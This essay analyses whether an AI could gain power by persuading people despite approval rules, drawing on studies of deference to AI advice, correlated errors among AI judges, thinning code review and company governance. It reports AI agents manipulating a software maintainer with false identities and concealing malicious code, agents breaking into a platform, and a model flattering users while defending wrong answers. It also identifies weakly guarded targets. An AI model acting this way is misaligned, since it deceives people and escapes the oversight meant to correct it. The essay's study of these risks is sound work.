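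The author supports the fourth premise with the example of tobacco executives, who long maintained that smoking was safe while others tried to correct them. These executives had a lot of money at stake, so their example is weak evidence about people who simply trust a good adviser. Corrections can also reach a company without passing through its AI, as when a supplier phones to ask why nobody has paid.

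The author limits the post's argument to AI that outperforms people at every remote job and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. The post mostly assumes that developers have failed to train the AI to behave as they want, that different AIs collude, and that nobody has taken precautions. The author accepts that a competing AI could help by exposing the first one's lies, but only if it wanted to and somebody had put it in a position to see them. Even then, an official who watched two AIs argue might pick a favorite, distrust both or dismiss the dispute as a glitch.

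One commenter objects that governments already have this problem with human technical advisers, who exaggerate the threats in their own fields and have political biases. Politicians trust them too much or too little, the commenter says, yet this has not destroyed any democracies. The author replies that misleading human advisers have found it hard to influence many decision makers at once, and that the decision makers still did most of the thinking about whether the advice was true. An AI could advise all of them and summarize the documents they would use to check its advice.

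The reply is convincing about the number of people an AI could reach. An accountant who misleads a finance chief usually isn't also advising the department head, the buyer and the treasury. The commenter accepts that officials would be tempted to defer to an AI that capable, but thinks "persuasion" is the wrong word for that deference. If that is right, the problem for organizations is broader than the post's title implies, because approvers might defer to an AI that was no better at arguing than their colleagues.

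### Experiments on people who use AI advice

An approver who doubts the AI's advice might ask it to justify itself. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick studied how GPT-4, a model from 2023, responds to such challenges, as Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Employees of Boston Consulting Group used the model to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check its answers. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, perhaps because only some participants challenged the model.

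When a consultant pushed back, GPT-4 gave more statistics to support its original recommendation. When challenged again, it apologized, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it combined claims about credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. It also defended wrong answers this way.

Questioning an AI inside the same chat is therefore a poor substitute for a second source. However, Walsh does not report how many consultants accepted a wrong answer because of these replies. Newer models may concede more readily, but a model that conceded to every objection would be no better as a check.

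*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment on tutoring decisions in which tutors and people recruited online saw an AI's suggested label for each case. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the online recruits 75.5 percent. A control group that saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions. If two of these tutors had to agree, and judged independently apart from seeing the same AI suggestion, both would be wrong in about 44 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong.

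*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) is more encouraging. Teams answering questions with AI help abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 1.7 percent of the time. The real contrast with the 66 percent is smaller, because that figure includes tutors who would have been wrong anyway, while the 1.7 percent counts only teams that started with the right answer. The teams were much worse at recovering from their own mistakes when an AI made the same mistake. If one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct AI advice 64.5 percent of the time.

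An approver may also consult several AI systems and be reassured when they agree. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with 127 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant joined two group chats, each with three AI agents. One was about a question of fact, such as whether koalas are bears, and the other was about a question of values, such as whether customers should always tip. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 before each chat and after each of its four rounds.

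The researchers varied how many agents opposed the participant. The fuller account, *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, gives these results:

| Agents' behaviour | Average shift on factual claims (points) | Switched sides on factual claims at least once | Average shift on value questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three oppose throughout | 31.2 | 68.3% | 11.1 |
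| One opposes, two support | 23.7 | 51.2% | 10.5 |
| One opposes, then the other two join it | 17.7 | 58.1% | 10.8 |

On factual claims, unanimous opposition from the agents moved people furthest, but the differences in how many people switched sides were too small to be statistically reliable. On value questions, the agents' positions made no detectable difference. These results are mildly reassuring about an AI that tries to win several people over to a cause, but less reassuring about one that misstates whether a supplier exists.

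All three agents were copies of GPT-4o with instructions about which side to take, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than one agent's opinion. Participants who noticed that the agents sounded scripted often suspected coordination and held more firmly to their own view. Participants who saw the other agents join the dissenter one by one ended up more confident than those who saw a lone dissenter throughout. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. An executive who sees three signatures already on a form may feel something similar, whether or not the signatories consulted the same assistant.

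The experiment does not isolate the effect of agreement, because three opposing agents also produce about three times as much opposing argument as one. The agents also opposed participants who had started out wrong, so some of the people who switched were correcting a mistake. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found similar pressure with panels of three AIs. People relied more on unanimous panels, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure, but people's decisions did not necessarily become more accurate.

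### Approving more than anyone can read

Approvers may turn to AI because they have too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to the company's code. A colleague usually reviews a pull request before it is merged into the main version, so the review works much like a second signature.

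Pull requests per developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. Total volume roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers commented on 39 percent of pull requests before the change and 21 percent afterwards, and approved about half without comment throughout.

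A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the work carefully, and the reviewers did not just approve AI's work unchecked. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. After the announcement, the AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9 percent more human comments. The reviewers seem to have run out of time for pull requests in general.

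Two signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because if developers had been merging code that broke the product, they would probably have had to undo more of it.

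But a steady merge rate is weak evidence that reviewers were catching mistakes, because careless reviewers merge bad code as well. The share of reverts can stay low because the total is growing, and it doesn't count defects that nobody has found yet. The more important gap for an AI takeover is that developers revert code that causes trouble, so they would have no reason to revert code that did its advertised job while also serving a hidden purpose. The study includes no known attempt to introduce such code, so it can't be used to estimate how many attempts the human or AI reviewers would have caught.

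The company was unusually keen on AI, but human review is declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI and found that human review generally declined as signs of AI-written code increased. Pull requests with signs of AI use typically got less human review than others, though the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up. The paper also describes a company, StrongDM, that instructs its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

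In He and colleagues' study, managers moved reviews to AI because people couldn't keep pace with AI's output, so a control weakened without anyone having to persuade the company. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose its influence through this kind of change, even if no AI seeks power. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, the institutions have less reason to give people what they want, and people become less able to steer them. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to be at a competitive disadvantage.

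An approval rule depends on both of these forms of influence. It is a deliberate control, but it works because the company needs somebody's judgment about the request. If AI supplies the judgment and a person only signs, an inspector who counts signatures will find nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues' claim about whole societies is an argument about the future, and companies differ from societies in a helpful way because a company loses money when it pays false invoices, however few people it employs. It should therefore still want good checks on payments after it stops needing human workers, though people may not be the ones doing the checking.

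### Keeping the judgments separate

Defenders of the objection can accept all this and reply that organizations could restore independence by using AI from different suppliers, checking requests against original records, or making approvers speak to the person who is asking. Researchers have tested the first measure directly, but only for honest mistakes. The evidence for the other two is indirect.

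Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers to a question. They compared models from Google with a panel from three other developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They also added five smaller models whose weights anyone can download. These are the results for 400 pairs of answers:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
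|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gemini models from Google | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six of these | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six plus five smaller models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Hossain and colleagues calculated the fourth column by dividing the number of judges *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Three judges from three developers were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With an error rate of about 8 percent each, this implies that a second judge would catch only about four in ten of the first one's mistakes, compared with more than nine in ten if they were independent.

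Using leading models from different developers therefore added almost no independence. Including the smaller models added much more, but they were worse judges, and the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models from different developers. Other studies found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and going beyond five brought little benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that models from the same developer shared more errors, so using different developers may help on some tasks.

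These experiments measure accidental errors, and none included an AI that was trying to get a bad request past the others. If one developer's AI has a secret aim, a rival's AI probably doesn't share it, even if both misread the same contracts. A second supplier could therefore protect a company much better against a dishonest AI than these correlations imply. It could also protect the company less well, because the dishonest AI might write requests that exploit errors that both models make.

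Original records give approvers separate information, as the phone call to the supplier did in the section on dual authorization, provided the AI couldn't have written them. The researchers in the consulting study recommend that employees verify facts outside the chat, but they did not test this advice. The closest thing to a test is the control group in *AI Knows Best?*, whose members saw no AI suggestions and avoided many of the mistakes that wrong suggestions caused.

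Working without AI doesn't make people fully independent either. In a cancer diagnosis experiment reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), majority votes of three people without AI help were 82.1 percent accurate, compared with the 87.4 percent expected if their errors had been independent. People who had AI help on the first 15 cases and then judged the next 15 without it shared fewer errors, and their majority votes were 93.2 percent accurate. Approvers might therefore learn from an AI on some requests and still judge others without it.

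Approvers can't read every original document, but they could read some at random. Suppose each approver reads the full contract for a random one in five requests, without telling the others which ones, and relies on the AI's summary for the rest. With one approver, a bad contract has a 20 percent chance of being read in full. With four, the chance that at least one of them reads it is 59 percent. Adding approvers therefore helps again, even though they all use the same assistant.

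The third proposal, a direct conversation with the requester, has the least evidence. The nearest test is *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), in which people saw second opinions from human peers alongside an AI's recommendation. The second opinions made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, whether or not the peers agreed with it. They also made people more likely to reject the AI's correct recommendations when the peers disagreed with them. But these peers had no stake in the decision, while an engineer whom an AI has won over will argue for what it wants done. In Schikora's bribery game, officials who talked to a partner who wanted the corrupt deal usually gave up their objections.

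A conversation should be a better check when the AI has deceived someone than when it has a committed ally. A department head who has read only the AI's summary will struggle to explain to the finance chief why the company needs so many machines. The engineer can lie more fluently, but she has to do it at human speed and from memory. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. A meeting without laptops would limit the engineer in a similar way, unless the finance chief asks the company's AI assistant beforehand which questions to put to her.

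## Targets that have no second approver

The engineer in these examples needs a finance chief's approval because her company requires it. The other main reply to the objection is that an AI can choose whom to approach and would avoid companies like hers. Its success would then depend on how well protected the weakest useful target is, even if the average organization guards its money well.

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 organizations require five people's consent, the other ten require only one person's, and the AI has a 30 percent chance of persuading each person. If it picks an organization at random, it succeeds about 0.5 percent of the time. If it tries the ten weak ones in turn, it has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If people report half of the attempts they refuse, as in the earlier model, that chance falls to 46 percent.

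The example assumes that the ten weak organizations have something worth taking. Most organizations add approvers as the sums grow, so a target with one approver usually has little worth taking. The reply therefore depends on exceptions, people who control a great deal and can use it without anyone's permission.

### Backing several would-be rulers

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong post, argues that an AI could take over without being vastly more persuasive than people. It could choose an ambitious person, or more realistically several, and help them take over a country. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed. The post's author thinks this much power would be enough for an AI that planned to build its own infrastructure and then do without people.

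The post grew out of a debate with a friend, who argued that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", so other people would already be competing for any easy way to gain influence. The friend also argued that, while a computer can be secure one minute and hacked the next, societies push back because people notice strange events and adapt to new tricks.

The author responds with the examples of Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon, then considers whether they were just lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, but an AI could wait for a crisis too, or help cause one. It could also support many candidates and put more effort into those who made progress.

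These historical examples show that one person can take over a country, but not how often such attempts succeed. The author accepts that most fail. If each candidate had an independent 1 percent chance, an AI that backed twenty would have an 18 percent chance of at least one success. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance, that would fall to 0.2 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of the odds for an ambitious politician with a brilliant adviser. Candidates in the same country would also hinder one another.

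The friend's point about rivals depends on who else has such an adviser. One commenter expects AI to make the contest more equal and draw more people into it, leaving power more widely spread. Another replies that the AI in the post would presumably not help people who opposed its aims. Rivals could still use a different developer's AI, unless one system was far ahead of the rest.

Backing a politician doesn't remove the need for approvers, either. He can decide to seek power without asking anyone, but then he needs donors, officials and voters, or soldiers if he attempts a coup. It helps the AI that these people don't have to know about it, but they can still refuse him for the usual reasons.

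Another commenter imagines a smaller scenario, in which a likeable AI brings together about five capable people who trust one another because they all trust it. This would make collusion easier, since the recruits would no longer have to sound each other out. The commenter also observes that young technical professionals, the most useful recruits, seem surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to an AI.

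### The head of an AI company

The post also suggests a more direct approach, winning over the leader of an AI company. Its author expects such leaders to be easier to persuade than most people, because they tend to be optimists about AI and everyone is biased towards things they helped create. A persuaded leader could let the AI tamper with the code the company's models write for other businesses and reach hundreds of millions of people through the company's chatbot.

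The author's argument that these leaders are easy to persuade is speculative, and people in such jobs have a lot of practice turning down requests. It is easier to find out who could overrule a leader an AI had persuaded, because several AI developers have had to publish their voting rules.

Elon Musk answers to the fewest people. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and filed to sell shares to the public that spring. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) reports that he held 85 percent of SpaceX's votes. Only the holders of a special class of shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he owns most of that class. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost wrote in *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, on behalf of public pension funds, that this rule was stricter than those at Meta, Alphabet or Snap, whose founders also have extra votes.

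Musk also chooses the directors who would review his decisions. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the stock exchange's rules excuse the company from having a majority of independent directors, though it must keep an independent audit committee.

In May 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 AI accelerators for $1.25 billion a month. After the first three months, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If an AI convinced Musk to give it those machines, the other shareholders could not outvote him. SpaceX has told investors that it may reclaim the capacity for its own projects, so an order to do so could look ordinary to the staff who carried it out. Investors and lenders would still question the loss of $15 billion a year in rent, but only after the decision, and they could not dismiss him.

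Anthropic divides the equivalent power among more people. Its seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, have 50.1 percent of the voting power, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). A majority of the seven decides how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An AI that had convinced Amodei would therefore need to convince three more co-founders. If it had a 30 percent chance of persuading each of the seven, and they judged independently, it would persuade at least four about 13 percent of the time. The real figure could well be higher, because the seven have worked together for years and have good reason to consult the same AI.

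Persuading four co-founders would also gain the AI less than persuading Musk. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the directors and can remove them. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it would have to appoint directors willing to do so. Anthropic told a reporter in 2023 that the trust could not remove its chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

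A board's power to dismiss a leader works more like an audit than a second signature, because the board uses it after the leader has acted. OpenAI has something closer to a second signature. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, a committee of the foundation's board has an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security decisions. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

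The committee has used this authority. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his testimony and calls it encouraging. But the group found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff to help oversee the company. OpenAI also hasn't published the contract that defines which decisions count as safety and security, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee would have to approve, for example, giving an AI wider access to internal systems.

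OpenAI's two boards also provide less independent review than two separate boards would, because they share members. The Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, but every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including chief executive Sam Altman. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had yet to name a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and the safety committee. He will attend the company's board meetings without a vote.

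OpenAI's history is a reason not to rely too heavily on a board's power to fire a leader. Its board fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Most of the directors who removed him lost their seats. A leader with loyal staff can evidently survive losing a board vote, although Altman needed hundreds of people to support him publicly.

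Boards usually vote on acquisitions and the largest contracts, while chief executives can decide without a vote how to use machines the company already owns. A convinced leader at any of these three companies could probably give an AI more computing time just by telling subordinates to arrange it, and Heartland's staff approved much stranger instructions. Keeping up the extra computing time for a year would be harder, because researchers would run short of machines and start asking why. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI could complain to a director with a say in whether the chief executive keeps his job, while a complaint at SpaceX could at most embarrass Musk.

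So the objection is weakest at the top of founder-controlled companies. Few people hold such a position, which limits how often an AI could try. If an AI had a 5 percent chance with each of ten such people, it would succeed with at least one about 40 percent of the time, if none of those who refused warned the others. These competitors seldom trust one another, but they would have an obvious interest in exposing a rival company's AI.

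### Private people and very small firms

Private people can spend their savings without asking anyone, and so can the owner of a one-person business. Banks may ask questions about a large transfer, but no colleague has to approve it. The difficulty for the AI is the size of the sums. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX works out at about $3,850 a month for each accelerator, including the supporting equipment. The next table applies that price to some illustrative sums:

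| Source of the money | Sum | Accelerators it would rent for a year | Time it would pay for the whole agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's savings | $200,000 | 4 | 7 minutes |
| Owner of a small firm | $2 million | 43 | 70 minutes |
| A million people giving $20 a month for a year | $240 million | 5,200 | 6 days |
| One billionaire | $1 billion | 22,000 | 24 days |

Small customers might pay more or less for computing power than Anthropic does, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. It would take 75,000 people with $200,000 each to pay for one year of the agreement, and Anthropic rents computing power from other companies as well.

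An AI that had escaped from its developer might still run a copy of itself on four accelerators paid for with one person's savings, and large companies' rules would not prevent this. To gain decisive power, it would then need far more money than any ordinary ally has.

The million donors giving $20 a month would be only about one in a thousand of the people who use the most popular chatbots, and many of those people already pay that much for a subscription. Their donations would rent a useful number of machines. But an AI couldn't raise the money secretly, because a million people would know where it was going and somebody would have to run the organization that collected it. The AI might not need secrecy if the cause was legal, such as a charity for the welfare of AI systems, but regulators and journalists could then watch how the charity spent its money.

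A billionaire comes closest to having a large fortune and nobody to answer to. But most very rich people hold their wealth in shares or property rather than cash, and a founder who sells a billion dollars of stock generally has to disclose it. The sale would also involve lawyers, brokers and financial advisers, but they work for the billionaire and will mostly do as he asks, so disclosure is probably the stronger protection. An AI with 22,000 accelerators for a year could train a capable successor, though it would still have much less computing power than the leading developers.

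### Volunteer software projects

Companies and governments rely on many small programs that are each looked after by one or two volunteers, called *maintainers*. A maintainer can usually accept a change to the code without asking anyone, even if the program runs on millions of machines. Such a project has almost no money to steal, but changing its code can give an attacker access to other people's computers.

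The best-known case is xz Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and unpaid. In 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful changes. In 2022, Collin received messages from several other accounts complaining about slow progress and pressing him to add another maintainer. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually shared control with Jia Tan, who in February 2024 released a version containing a hidden *backdoor*, a way for an intruder to take over computers that ran it.

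Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, stopped it after noticing that logging in to a test machine took about half a second too long. He looked for the cause and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the altered version had reached mainly test editions of Linux and few of the stable ones that companies run. Many investigators believe that Jia Tan and the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation, but nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

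In July 2026, an AI agent tried something similar during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the attempts, agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

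In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and pressed one of them to accept the code, using false identities it had created. The maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused. When somebody challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI's security team then noticed unusual data leaving its systems and shut down the tests within about an hour. AISI found no evidence that the attempts had caused real harm.

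AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that the maintainer was a real person. In some attempts, an error in the prompt also led agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended limits. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use, but it is better evidence that a current model can try to manipulate an approver without being told to. That matters because the argument usually relies on imagined systems.

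In one case a single maintainer gave way over two years, and in the other a single maintainer held out for a few days. Two cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and any list would omit successful attempts that nobody has noticed. AISI thinks that several of the agents' attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance stopped them.

The two cases also show that a count of required consents leaves out the protection outsiders can provide. Freund had no role in approving changes to xz Utils. In the AISI case, a member of the public suspected the agent's code and opened it in a secure environment, where it could do no damage. Anyone can read the code of an open project, so a maintainer who works alone may have many unofficial reviewers. They are less dependable than a second approver because none of them is required to check the code.

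Neither case would count as a persuasion-only takeover, even if it had succeeded, because the code would still have had to break into computers. Volunteer projects are a much more serious weakness if the AI can both talk to people and write malicious code, as Mythos 5 can.

### Pressure from users

An AI might also get its way without approaching anyone inside an organization, if enough people outside demand what it wants. OpenAI faced outside pressure after it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some compared losing it to losing a friend. They protested online, and within about a day Altman said paying subscribers could have it back.

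OpenAI's approvers agreed to restore GPT-4o because their customers persuaded them, and keeping subscribers happy is a normal business reason for restoring a product. No one at OpenAI had to be fond of GPT-4o, so in one sense an AI's influence on its users moved the company without the AI persuading any approver. But there is no evidence that GPT-4o planned the protest or wanted to stay in service. Customers have also forced companies to bring back discontinued products that could do neither, including a soft drink.

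The episode still shows a weakness in counting approvers, because a public campaign reaches all of them at once. If angry customers worry the head of product, they probably worry the finance chief and the chief executive too, so the executives' approvals are far from independent. An AI that deliberately caused such a campaign could influence every executive through people who don't know one another.

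A public campaign could only ask for things that people are willing to demand openly. Users might campaign to keep a model running, or even to have its weights published, but they are much less likely to campaign for a secret payment to an unknown supplier. Executives would also have time to think about a public demand and hear from people who opposed it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 despite renewed protests, explaining that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. They may have been as attached to the model as ever, but six months after the first protest, their attachment was no longer enough to change the decision.

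All these routes depend on somebody's consent. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't have to persuade anyone, so such cases show another way to get resources and do not refute a claim about persuasion.
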